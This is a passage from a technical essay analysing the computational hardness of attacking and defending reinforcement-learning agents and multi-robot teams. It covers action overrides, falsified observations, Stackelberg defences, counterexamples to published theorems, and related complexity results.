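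The meta-MDP grows in proportion to the number of possible memories. Lusena and colleagues similarly treat finite-memory policies as ordinary policies over pairs of state and memory. The number of possible memories grows exponentially with the number of observations the victim remembers. With ten possible observations, a victim that remembers the last three has 1,000 possible memories, and one that remembers the last ten has 10 billion.

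McMahan and colleagues' result remains polynomial only because they measure the policy's size by a table that lists an action distribution for every possible history, and nobody writes a recurrent neural network in that form. There is evidence that no fast general method exists for policies with unrestricted memory. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) constructs a game with only 2H states in which finding a best response to an opponent with memory is as hard as learning parities with noise. In that problem, a learner must find the hidden subset of bits that determines whether an answer is odd or even, when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers believe this takes more than polynomial time, but have not proved it.

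### Many victims

McMahan and colleagues treat a team as one victim with a large action set, and say that all their results therefore stay the same.

That is correct as long as the game comes as a complete table of joint actions, but such a table quickly becomes too large. Ten agents with five actions each already have 9,765,625 joint actions. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) notes that a team treated as a single "metaplayer" has a number of actions exponential in the team's size, even if each member has only two. The number of joint observations grows in the same way, and the number of states often does too. Ten robots that can each occupy any of 20 cells have about 10 trillion joint positions. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of such a table is exponential in the number of robots.

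An older result about repeated games shows the same divide. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, considers a player whose opponents are known finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of memory states. Computing a best response takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. The victims' memory adds to the problem, because ten victims with four memory states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint memory states.

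Engineers would normally describe a large team compactly, with a rule for each robot and for the objects around it. The attacker's problem can be provably intractable relative to the size of such a description. Lusena and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a compactly described MDP is EXP-hard. Unlike NP-hardness, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P and NP differ. The result also applies to attackers, because an attacker who can replace every action with any other controls the environment completely, which makes every MDP a special case of the attack problem.

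The worst attack may be too large to write down. According to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), the size of an explicit policy for a compactly described MDP is exponential in the number of state variables. Some optimal policies have a much shorter form, such as "always do the same thing", but the paper shows that they cannot all have one unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are equal.

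Real attackers may face easier problems than these worst cases. Suppose the attacker can override only one robot out of ten, and all ten follow deterministic policies based on a visible state. The state then determines what the other nine will do, so the attacker has five options at each step and doesn't need a table of joint actions. An attacker that learns by simulating the team can also do without the table, because each simulated step uses only one joint action. A large number of robots therefore doesn't necessarily make the attack hard to compute by itself, though a large number of states still can.

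The attacker may also choose which agents to compromise. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who picks k out of N agents at the start and then controls their actions, while the others keep their fixed policies. The paper proves that picking the most damaging group is NP-hard. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000.

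This does not contradict Proposition 2. If each agent has at least two actions, the table of joint actions has at least 2^N entries. There are only 2^N possible groups, so trying every group takes time polynomial in the table's size. The problem is hard in Li and colleagues' model because that model does not use the table. Instead, each agent responds to its own state and to the overall distribution of the agents' states and actions (a mean-field approximation).

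Training a new attacker for every candidate group would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues estimate the damage from recordings of the team's normal behaviour. Their estimate lowers each agent's value by a penalty proportional to

ε + ξ + εξ

where ε is the degree to which the attacker controls that agent and ξ is the average degree of control over the whole team. The penalty also grows with the size of the rewards at stake. The attacker then adds agents to its group one at a time, either by taking the one with the largest estimated damage or by using reinforcement learning to plan the whole sequence.

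The researchers tested this on teams of 50 to 400 agents in two learned tasks and one simulated flock that follows fixed rules. At least one of the two versions beat all five alternative methods in 17 of 18 settings. In a simulated battle with 144 agents, compromising 18 at random left the team with an average reward of 731. Choosing the 18 greedily lowered this to 611, and planning the sequence lowered it to 505. The estimates correlated with the results of attacks that the researchers trained, at 0.97 in the battle task and 0.91 in a taxi task.

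A defender can use such a search to find which agents to protect first. In the battle, these were the agents that met the enemy most often, and in the taxi task they were the ones near the centre, where most requests came from. But the search may miss a more damaging group, and the attack trained for the chosen group may not be the best one for it. A reward of 505 therefore shows that an attacker can do at least that much damage. An exact solution of the meta-MDP would give the maximum.

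## Computing a defence when agents see the true state

McMahan and colleagues look for a policy that does well even when the attacker knows the policy and responds with the best attack available. Training robots only against known attacks may leave them vulnerable to a new one. McMahan and colleagues add that an attacker can lie about its method to lure the robots into a policy that benefits the attacker.

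### The defence problem

The victims commit to a policy, and the attacker responds with the attack that earns it the most under its own reward function g, which may not be the attack that hurts the victims most. The defence problem is to find the policy that leaves the victims with the highest value after this response. The solution is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that when several attacks are equally good for the attacker, it chooses the one that is worst for the victims. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes it chooses the one that is best for them, which a defender can hardly rely on. The two equilibria are the same if the attacker is purely adversarial, with g = −r, because all its best attacks then leave the victims with the same value.

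Evaluating one policy is comparatively easy, since solving the meta-MDP gives its value under attack. But there are too many policies to evaluate them all. A grid of 100 cells with five actions per cell has about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies.

### Turning the meta-MDP into a game

In the meta-MDP, the victims' response to an observation is a chance event because their policy is fixed. McMahan and colleagues make this response a decision, which adds a fifth sub-step in which the victims see the observation o† passed on by the attacker, true or false, and choose an action. The attacker's four decisions stay the same. At the end of the time step, the victims receive the reported reward r† and the attacker receives its reward g. The discount factor per sub-step is γ^(1/5).

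Only one player moves in each sub-step, so this is a turn-based stochastic game. In general it is partially observable, because the victims see o† rather than s, and finding a good defence is then NP-hard. But if the victims normally see the whole state and the attacker cannot falsify what they see, the sub-step for false observations disappears and the victims see the true state when they act. The attacker can still change the state, for example by carrying a robot to another cell, but the robot then sees the cell it is now in.

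Limiting the number of alterations can make the problem hard again, because victims who cannot see the attacks don't know how many the attacker has left. They can ignore the limit and prepare for an unlimited attacker, which is safe but may be too cautious.

### An attacker who only wants to do damage

If the attacker is purely adversarial, the game is zero-sum. The victims then lose nothing by committing to a policy first, because the most they can guarantee themselves equals the least the attacker can hold them to. They also have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, and according to Proposition 6 in McMahan and colleagues' paper, they can compute one in polynomial time. As with computing the attack, this requires rewards to take finitely many values unless the attacker cannot alter them.

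One suitable algorithm is strategy iteration. It starts with any policy for the victims and computes the attacker's best response, which gives a value for every state. Wherever another action would now give the victims a higher value, the algorithm switches to that action. It then computes the attacker's new best response and continues until no switch helps. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than

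(m / (1 − γ)) × log(n / (1 − γ))

where n is the number of states and m the total number of actions. This was the first algorithm for these games whose number of arithmetic operations had a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

The polynomial-time result in Proposition 6 requires a constant discount factor γ. Splitting each time step into five is harmless when γ = 0.9, since it raises 1/(1 − γ) only from 10 to about 48. The bound on the number of rounds becomes very large when γ is very close to 1. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits to write down, but it gives a bound of more than 10¹⁵ rounds. The result therefore applies to problems in which the distant future counts for clearly less than the present.

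Proposition 6 also covers victims who have to learn how the environment behaves, and guarantees that a polynomial number of samples is enough. The victims can write down the feasible sets themselves without watching real attacks, so they only have to estimate how the environment responds to each state and action.

### Backward induction

With a finite horizon of H steps, the victims can compute their defence by working backwards. Since they see the state, B(s, a) and B(s, a, r) can stand for the feasible sets of actions and rewards. Let V_h(s) be the total reward the victims can guarantee from step h onwards when they are about to act in state s, with V_{H+1} = 0. The recursion in the appendix of McMahan and colleagues' paper then becomes, for an adversarial attacker,

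V_h(s) = max over a of min over a† ∈ B(s, a) of { E[min over r† ∈ B(s, a†, r) of r†] + E[min over s† ∈ B(s′) of V_{h+1}(s†)] }

The first expectation is over the reward r that follows a† in state s, and the second is over the next state s′. The victims choose a, and the attacker replaces it with the most harmful substitute, a†. The attacker sees the resulting reward before falsifying it and sees s′ before changing it, so the last two minima are inside the expectations. The attacker can also change the initial state, so the guaranteed total is the minimum of V₁(s†) over s† ∈ B(s).

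If false rewards are only false reports, the minimum over r† should be removed, because it would make the victims give up real reward to protect a reported reward that has no effect.

Suppose a robot has two steps to deliver a parcel. It starts in a guarded hall and can go to a dock or a ramp. A delivery earns a reward of 5 at the dock and 3 at the ramp, but at the dock the attacker can change "deliver" to "drop", which gives a reward of -10. The robot can also wait at the dock for a reward of 0, and the attacker cannot alter that command. Backward induction starts with the second step.

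| Place | Action | Reward without an attack | Worst reward | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | Deliver | 5 | −10 | |
| Dock | Wait | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Ramp | Deliver | 3 | 3 | Deliver |

The dock is worth 0 and the ramp 3, so the robot goes to the ramp. An ordinary planner would choose the dock and earn 5 without an attack, but −10 with one. On days without an attack, the robot earns 2 less with the defence than it would with the ordinary planner.

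The calculation is fast if the game fits in a table. For action attacks on a grid with 100 cells, five actions and 20 steps, it compares at most 100 × 5 × 5 × 20 = 50,000 pairs of an action and a substitute.

### The grid experiment

McMahan and colleagues tried the method on a 10-by-10 grid in which some cells contain lava. A robot starts in the top left cell and has 20 steps. It earns 1 for entering the bottom right cell and 1 for each further step it spends there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters lava. Reaching the bottom right cell takes at least 18 steps, so the highest possible total is 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and the bottom left.

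| Robot's policy | Attack | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal without an attack | None | 3 |
| Optimal without an attack | False perceived state | −100 |
| Optimal without an attack | Change of the true state | 0 |
| Optimal without an attack | Change of action | −160 |
| Defence | Strongest available | 3 |

The ordinary policy leads through the top right region, and any of the three attacks stops the robot from reaching its goal. An attacker who falsifies the state the robot perceives tricks it into walking into lava, which does damage equal to five penalties. An attacker who controls its actions drives it there directly, which does damage equal to eight. Moving the robot does the least damage, although it looks like the most powerful attack, because a robot that finds itself in lava walks out again.

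The defence policy takes a route between the two regions. The attacker cannot act anywhere along this route, so it is safe even from false observations, which the algorithm cannot handle in general.

The experiment confirms that the algorithm finds a safe route when there is one. It gives little idea of how much reward is usually lost by being robust, because the safe route on this map is as short as the dangerous one. If the safe route were two moves longer, the robot would arrive at the last step and earn 1, and if it were four moves longer, the robot would not arrive in time and would earn nothing.

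The large difference between the two policies is also partly due to luck. Both are optimal when there is no attack, so an ordinary planner that broke the tie differently could have taken the safe route without knowing about the attacker. The map has a single robot whose moves always succeed. A robot that sometimes slips could end up in an attackable region despite its plan, and the gap in the map could be too narrow for a whole team.

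### Attackers with goals of their own

McMahan and colleagues' Theorem 2 claims more than a defence against adversarial attackers. It states that if the horizon is finite, the state is visible and the attacker cannot falsify observations, the victims can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time whatever the attacker wants. (The condition on rewards stays the same.)

The algorithm is again backward induction, but each feasible set in the recursion shrinks to the alterations that are best for the attacker. For actions, these are the a† ∈ B(s, a) that maximise

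E[g(s, a†, r†)] + E[U_{h+1}(s†)]

where U is the attacker's own value, and r† and s† are its best choices in the sub-steps that follow. The algorithm has already fixed the victims' later actions when it computes this.

The algorithm can fail to find the optimal defence. Suppose, for example, that the attacker owns two charging stations, X and Y. A robot arrives at X, and the attacker can either leave it there or tow it to Y. At Y the robot can accept a higher price (c) or refuse and lose its shift (d).

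| Outcome | Robot's reward | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y, then c | 1 | 2 |
| Y, then d | 0 | 0 |

This game meets all the conditions of Theorem 2. It has one time step, fixed rewards and a visible state, and the attacker can only change the true state.

Backward induction starts at Y and picks c, which is better for the robot there than d. The attacker expects c and tows the robot to Y, so the robot gets 1. If the robot commits to d instead, the attacker would earn nothing at Y, so it leaves the robot at X, where the robot gets 2. A company with a policy of refusing to pay ransoms relies on the same logic.

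According to the proof of Theorem 2, an optimal policy must also act optimally at every later state that play can reach, because the victims could otherwise gain by improving their later actions. In the example, however, changing d to c to improve a later action also changes where the attacker sends the robot. Commitment is valuable because it lets a player bind itself to an action it would regret when the time comes. Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can do this.

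This difference disappears when the attacker is adversarial. A threat to accept a lower reward at Y cannot deter an attacker who wants the robot's reward to be low, so the recursion remains correct for adversarial attackers. Theorem 2 also needs to be restricted to adversarial attackers. Neither the March 2024 conference paper nor the longer preprint with the proofs includes this restriction, and both explicitly allow the attacker any goal in this setting.

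A better algorithm probably won't make the general claim hold. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) proves that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. One of its constructions, which fits the attack model, encodes the knapsack problem of choosing items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

In the language of attacks, the attacker first decides whether to quit, at a cost equal to the weight limit, or to continue. If it continues, chance selects an item. The attacker can then comply, which gives the victim the item's value and costs the attacker its weight, or refuse. After a refusal the victim can punish the attacker by the same weight or do nothing, and it earns 0 either way. (The construction multiplies the payoffs for each item by the number of items, to offset the random selection.)

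A threat of punishment makes the attacker comply, but every threat also makes it less attractive for the attacker to continue. Choosing which refusals to punish is the knapsack problem. Suppose there are three items with weights 3, 4 and 5, values 4, 5 and 7, and a weight limit of 8. The victim gets 0 if it never punishes, because the attacker always refuses. It also gets 0 if it always punishes, because the threatened weights add up to 12, which is over the limit, and the attacker quits. The best policy punishes refusals only for the items that weigh 3 and 5, and is worth 11.

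Letchford and colleagues break ties in favour of the player who commits, whereas the defence problem breaks them against the victim. With whole-number weights, making punishment slightly heavier than compliance and raising the penalty for quitting by one half removes this difference, because the attacker then has a strict preference wherever the proof depends on one. The game lasts three steps, its state is visible, and the attacker only needs to override actions. Theorem 2 therefore cannot hold for all attackers unless P = NP.

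Randomising can help the victim, although McMahan and colleagues also argue that it never does, because the attacker sees the victim's actual choice before responding. The attacker can make earlier decisions based on what it expects the victim to do. In a modified version of the example, X gives the robot 0 and the attacker 1. At Y, action c gives the robot 2 and the attacker 0, while action d gives the robot 0 and the attacker 3. If the robot always picks c, the attacker stays at X and the robot gets 0. If it always picks d, the robot gets 0 at Y. If it picks c 60% of the time and d otherwise, the attacker expects 1.2 at Y and goes there, and the robot also gets 1.2 on average.

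The robot can do better by raising that probability towards two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds the attacker is indifferent and the tie is broken against the robot, so the robot's value drops to 0. The robot's value can get arbitrarily close to 4/3, but no policy achieves it, so this game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Letchford and colleagues break ties in the defender's favour so that an optimal commitment exists. A defender who keeps the cautious rule has to accept a nearly optimal policy.

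The "purely adversarial" condition is narrower than it sounds. It excludes an attacker whose reward falls with each alteration, for example because altering risks exposure. Even exactly opposite rewards are not enough if the two sides discount the future differently, and *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small game. In the first state, the attacker chooses at each step whether to hold the victim there, where neither side gains or loses anything, or let it into a second state. From there the victim either loses 1 to the attacker and returns to the first state, or leaves for a third state and gains 1 at every step from then on.

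If both sides have a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the attacker never lets the victim in and the game is worth 0. An attacker with γ = 0.1 cares about little beyond the next payment. If the victim commits to paying and returning slightly more than 10 times out of 19, this attacker lets it in, and the victim's value is about 6.6. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best commitment in such games may need both memory and randomisation, and that computing it is NP-hard.

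### What the victims can still compute

Victims who are unsure of the attacker's goal can still solve the zero-sum game. Its solution guarantees a minimum reward against every attack in the feasible sets, but the victims may give up reward they could have had. In the charging example, the solution guarantees 1, while committing to d would earn 2 against an attacker who wants to make money. If the defender has misjudged the attacker and it only wants to do damage, it would respond to d by towing the robot to Y, leaving the robot with 0.

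A defender who does know the attacker's goal has better options in some games. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues show in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that the best deterministic commitment takes polynomial time to compute if a finite turn-based game has no chance events. Their algorithm needs about |S| × (|S| + |Z|) operations, where |S| is the number of decision points and |Z| the number of end points. Chance makes the problem NP-hard, as in the knapsack game, but they can still approximate the best commitment to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in that accuracy and the size of the game.

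That approximation needs the game as a tree with a separate branch for every possible history, and this tree can be enormous. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, give the example of a game in which two players take turns removing one or two matches from a table. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of matches, while the number of states grows only linearly, because a state is just the number of matches left and whose turn it is.

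Their own algorithm works on the compact form and allows for chance, but it changes the rules by also letting the player who commits send the other player a recommendation whenever it is that player's turn to act. Under these rules, the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time. Backward induction keeps one number for the victim in each state, whereas this algorithm works with a curve that gives the victim's best reward for each reward the attacker might receive. In the charging example, it would keep considering both c and d at Y. A full curve can have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm computes only the points it needs.

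Few defenders have a channel for advising their attackers, and few attackers would follow the advice. The value that Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer's algorithm computes is still a useful upper bound on what a defence without such a channel can achieve, because a victim that has the channel can always leave it unused. The zero-sum solution gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are close, the victims can adopt the zero-sum policy and stop looking for a better one.

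### Several victims

McMahan and colleagues extend their defence to several victims by treating them as one player who chooses the joint action. This makes sense for a team with a common goal, or for an operator who can add up the robots' rewards and impose a policy. In the corridor, sending either robot first gives a total of 19, so the order wouldn't matter to an operator, although each robot would earn more reward by going first. If the robots choose their own policies, the defence must also be an equilibrium among the victims, and finding one involves the difficulties of general Markov games.

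McMahan and colleagues warn that the victims may have to correlate their actions. When the attacker is adversarial and the victims see the true state, some optimal joint policy is deterministic, so each robot can look up its own part without a shared random signal. But all the robots must use the same policy. If they compute their policies separately and break the tie between "A first" and "B first" differently, they may collide. Shared randomness can matter when randomising helps, for example against an attacker with its own goals.

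The order of moves especially matters when the attacker controls only some of the robots. Suppose it can override A's commands and wants to minimise the combined reward in the corridor. In McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker sees both robots' commands before it acts, so it can make A collide with B whenever B goes and wait whenever B waits. B's best policy is to wait forever, which gives the team a reward of 0. Randomising doesn't help B, because the attacker sees which command B picks before acting.

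Now suppose the attacker has taken over A itself and must choose A's action without knowing B's. If B goes with probability 0.34 at each step until one of them has crossed, the team has a guaranteed value of about 8.4. This game is no longer turn-based, so Proposition 6 does not apply. The turn-based solution is still safe, but a defender who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the corridor is useless.

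The size of the joint action set limits the method much as it limits the computation of an attack. For ten robots with five actions each, and an attacker who can override one particular robot, backward induction has to compare about 49 million pairs of a joint action and a substitute action in each state at each step.

Research on robust Markov games avoids this growth, at least in the amount of data, by asking for something different. In Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the threat is an error in the transition probabilities. The true ones may be any mixture

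(1 − R) × P⁰ + R × P′

where P⁰ is the known model, P′ is arbitrary and R is between 0 and 1. Each agent i prepares for the P′ that is worst for it, so its value satisfies

V_{i,h}(s) = E[r_{i,h}(s, **a**) + (1 − R) Σ P⁰_h(s′ | s, **a**) V_{i,h+1}(s′) + R × min over s′ of V_{i,h+1}(s′)]

For a team with one shared reward, this amounts to an attacker who, with probability R at each step, can move the team to any state.

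Jiao and Li's algorithm finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, one in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about

H³ × S × (A₁ + … + A_m) × min{H, 1/R} / ε²

samples, where S is the number of states and A_i is the number of actions of agent i. The action counts of ten robots with five actions add up to 50. Several earlier bounds for robust Markov games contain the product of the counts instead, which is 9,765,625. Jiao and Li also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer samples than a similar expression in which the largest single action count replaces the sum. For a small team, their algorithm is therefore close to the best possible.

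The saving comes from trying each agent's actions separately instead of trying every joint action. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, and for each agent, it tries every action while the other agents act according to their current policies. It then shifts the agent's policy towards the actions that have done well, and repeats. This requires a simulator that can start in any state.

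Jiao and Li's bound does not apply to the defence problem. Their model limits how often the worst case can occur, whereas a feasible set may let the attacker act at every step. Their solution also only needs to be an equilibrium, which may not be the team's best policy. If two robots earn a reward only when they lift a crate together, "neither lifts" is an equilibrium, because neither robot gains by lifting alone. Jiao and Li's algorithm starts from random actions, so it would probably learn that lifting together earns the reward, but a team that never lifts the crate would still satisfy its guarantee.

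## Defending when observations can be falsified

Victims who see the true state can compute a defence against a purely adversarial attacker in polynomial time. That method fails when the attacker can falsify the victims' observations, because they may then receive the same observation in states that require different actions. They also can't correct for false observations as they would for a noisy sensor, because the attacker chooses the errors.

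### A single false reading

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to the left or right door, and each door is correct half the time. The robot earns 1 at the correct door and 0 at the other. A sensor reports which door is correct, but the attacker can switch the report to the other door. The table gives the robot's reward under the worst attack.

| Robot's policy | If left is correct | If right is correct | Average |
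| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Doing the opposite of what the sensor reports also earns 0, because the attacker then does not change the report. No policy can guarantee an average above 1/2, since the attacker can make the sensor report "left" every time, which gives the robot no information.

Tossing a coin doesn't improve the average here, but it protects a robot that is wrong about how often each door is correct. If the right-hand door is always correct, always going left earns 0, while tossing a coin still earns 1/2 on average.

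The robot also has no policy that is best in both cases. Only "always go left" guarantees a reward of 1 when left is correct, and it earns nothing when right is correct.

### When randomising and memory help

Now suppose the robot delivers parcels indefinitely, with γ = 0.9. The correct door changes after each successful delivery and stays the same after a failure. The attacker can still swap every report, and the robot never learns whether a delivery succeeded.

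A robot that neither randomises nor remembers can do no better than always use the same door. It succeeds at most once, so its value is 0.5. Tossing a coin each time succeeds half the time and is worth 5, the most that any memoryless policy can guarantee. A robot that remembers its last choice can alternate between the doors. Only its first choice can be wrong, so this policy is worth 9.5 on average, even though it ignores the sensor.

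Memory also lets the victim compare readings. Suppose the correct door stays the same for three steps, the robot acts only at the third, and the attacker can swap at most one of the three reports. A majority vote is always right and earns 1. A robot that uses only the latest report can guarantee no more than 1/2, because the attacker can use its one swap on that report. If the attacker can swap all three, the majority vote doesn't help either.

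### The game behind the defence problem

When the attacker can falsify observations, its turn-based game with the victims is partially observable. McMahan and colleagues state that any weak Stackelberg equilibrium of this game gives an optimal defence (Proposition 3). If the attacker is purely adversarial, a Nash equilibrium is enough (Proposition 4), so the victims can use any planning algorithm for partially observable, turn-based zero-sum games. They can also learn a defence, but only with an algorithm that each side can run separately, because the victims don't see the alterations and the attacker won't cooperate. In practice, the defender has to simulate the attacker.

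Both propositions allow policies that use the whole history. For a single victim whose observations are under attack, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that such an equilibrium always exists when the probabilities of the starting states are fixed and both sides can use their full histories. Under these conditions, the victim's optimal defences are exactly the policies it can play in a Nash equilibrium.

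The starting probabilities have to be fixed because there may be no policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues showed this for memoryless policies in 2020 and left open whether memory would help. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the same is true of policies with memory. The one-parcel example is enough to show this, since a robot that acts once has no history to use, but their example also covers a victim with unlimited time to learn. This victim earns nothing from state s₁ unless it eventually tries action a₂, but it earns the maximum from s₃ only if it never tries a₂. An attacker in s₃ can send the readings that the victim would get in s₁, and so trick any policy that eventually tries a₂ in s₁ into trying it in s₃.

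Memoryless policies can cause a further problem, as an example from Kaplowitz and colleagues illustrates. The victim picks an action, the game moves to one of two states, the attacker sends a reading, and the victim picks a final action. They give the game's value as 0.25 if both sides are memoryless and 0 if both can use history, and conclude that an attacker with memory leaves the victim worse off.

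But the victim earns 0.25 when the *attacker* commits first to a memoryless attack and the victim responds to it. The paper lists a victim policy for this case that starts with action A, then answers the readings s₁, s₂ and s₃ with A, B and C respectively. After the first move, the true state is s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. An attacker who knows the policy can report s₂ as s₃, so that the victim loses 1, and s₃ as s₁, so that it loses 2. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore −1.5.

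A policy that plays A first and then B, regardless of the reading, guarantees 0. No policy can guarantee more, even with memory. Memoryless players have no Nash equilibrium in this game because the value depends on which player commits first. An evaluator should therefore check which side committed first before treating a reported "equilibrium value" as a guarantee.

### Why the best defence is hard to compute

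McMahan and colleagues show that the defence problem contains every POMDP as a special case. Their reduction works as follows.

1. Take any POMDP and rewrite it so that each state s always produces the same observation, o(s). This enlarges it only polynomially.
2. Name each observation after one of the states that produce it, so that every observation looks like a report of a state. If three aisles look identical to a robot, o(s) is "aisle 1" in all three.
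3. Build a Markov decision process with the same states, actions and rewards, in which the victim would normally see the state.
4. Let the attacker falsify only the observation, with B(s) = {o(s)}.

The attacker must report "aisle 1" in every aisle, so the victim sees exactly what it would have seen in the POMDP. The best defence is therefore the best POMDP policy, and this remains true if the victim is restricted to any class of policies, such as those without memory. An algorithm that solved every defence problem would also solve every POMDP.

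This attacker can't report the truth, but letting it do so would change nothing. If B(s) = {s, o(s)}, the victim can treat a report of "aisle 2" or "aisle 3" as "aisle 1", and the attacker can still send "aisle 1".

Proposition 5 states that even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard to compute when both sides are limited to memoryless policies. For deterministic policies, the proof relies on a hardness result by Lusena and colleagues that covers approximate solutions. For randomised policies, it relies on *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011), which proves that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. The evidence against fast approximation is therefore weaker for randomised policies.

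Vlassis and colleagues' NP-hardness result holds even for a "blind" controller, which uses the same action probabilities at every step whatever it observes. If the attacker can replace any observation with any other, a memoryless victim may as well ignore its observations, so its best defence is the best blind controller. Computing the best randomised defence is therefore NP-hard even when the attacker has no limits on what it can report. If the same victim doesn't randomise, it always takes the same action, so it only has to compare its actions one by one.

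Policies with memory can get more reward, but the best one is harder to find. According to *My Brain is Full* (2013), finding an optimal POMDP policy is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon and uncomputable over an infinite one. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of storage, and it includes all of NP. With a discount factor below 1, an algorithm can still approximate the best value to any precision, because rewards far in the future hardly count. If the victim is limited to a fixed number of memory states, finding its best policy is only as hard as finding the best memoryless one.

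### Teams whose members receive different readings

In McMahan and colleagues' setting, the team acts as one player who sees all the readings. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that each act on their own reading. All agents earn the same reward. Each agent has its own adversary, which knows the true state and reports either that state or a permitted false one. The policies have no memory.

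Han and colleagues first consider an equilibrium among all the agents and adversaries. Let π* be the agents' policies and χ* the adversaries', and let the subscript −i mean "everyone except number i". These policies form a *robust total Nash equilibrium* if, for every i, every alternative πᵢ or χᵢ and every starting state s,

V(s; πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ, χ*) ≤ V(s; π*, χ*) ≤ V(s; π*, χᵢ, χ*₋ᵢ)

No agent can raise the team's value, and no adversary can lower it, by changing only its own policy. "Total" means this holds from every starting state.

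Some games have no such equilibrium (Theorem 4.7). The proof uses a game with two agents, two actions and two states. The team earns 1 in state 1 if both agents choose the same action, and 1 in state 2 if they choose different ones. The state stays the same after a success and changes after a failure. With γ = 0.99, always matching each other's actions is worth 100 from state 1, and always choosing different actions is worth 100 from state 2. According to the proof, the agents would have to do both in an equilibrium, which is impossible.

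However, this game has a robust total Nash equilibrium, in which each agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin at every step. If one agent does something else, the two actions still match half the time, and false readings make no difference because neither agent uses them. The value is 50 from both states, and no single agent or adversary can change it. The proof doesn't account for equilibria that are bad for the team, which can exist because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

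The theorem is still true, and the parcel example proves it. Against any fixed attack, always going left would earn the robot 1 when left is correct, and always going right would earn it 1 when right is correct. In a total equilibrium, the robot would therefore have to earn 1 in both cases, which is possible only if the readings reveal the correct door and the robot acts on them. But the attacker would then gain by swapping the readings, so no total equilibrium exists. Adding a second robot whose actions have no effect makes this a two-agent game.

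Han and colleagues propose a *robust agent policy* instead, which maximises

E[min over χ of V(s₀; π, χ)]

where the average is over the starting state s₀. They prove that such a policy always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The worst-case value changes continuously with the agents' action probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded, so some policy reaches the maximum.

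This is a better goal for a team than the equilibrium. In the two-state game, suppose one agent always picks the first action and the other always picks the second. If they start in state 2, they succeed at every step. If they start in state 1, they fail once, move to state 2 and succeed from then on. When both starting states are equally likely, these fixed choices guarantee 99.5, almost twice as much as the coin-toss equilibrium.

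A robust agent policy also solves McMahan and colleagues' defence problem for a purely adversarial attacker who falsifies only observations, provided the agents have no memory and don't share their readings. The separate adversaries all minimise the same reward, so once the agents have committed to a policy, the adversaries are equivalent to one attacker. Han and colleagues' non-existence result doesn't contradict Proposition 4, because their equilibrium has to hold from every starting state, while McMahan and colleagues fix the starting probabilities and allow memory.

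Kaplowitz and colleagues' existence proof doesn't apply directly to a team that cannot pool its observations, because it assumes a single victim that remembers everything it has seen. Over a finite horizon, the team can get around this by choosing a joint plan at random before the game begins and hiding the choice from the attacker.

Computing a defence can be even harder for a team than for a single victim. If each agent's adversary has only one permitted report, the agents face a decentralised POMDP, in which each agent sees something different. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving such problems over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so no general polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.

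Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, searches for a robust policy but is not guaranteed to find one. Each agent has one neural network that chooses actions and another that acts as its adversary. A shared "critic" network receives the true state during training and estimates the team's future reward. The algorithm adjusts the action networks to raise this estimate and the adversary networks to lower it.

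The researchers tested RMA3C in four small simulated tasks. In one, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and scores closer to zero are better. A standard method, MADDPG, scored about −389 with true readings and −538 against the adversaries that RMA3C had trained. RMA3C scored −401 against the same adversaries. This is good evidence that RMA3C is robust to those adversaries, but it doesn't show that RMA3C is robust to the worst possible attack.

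### Computing a defence that uses memory

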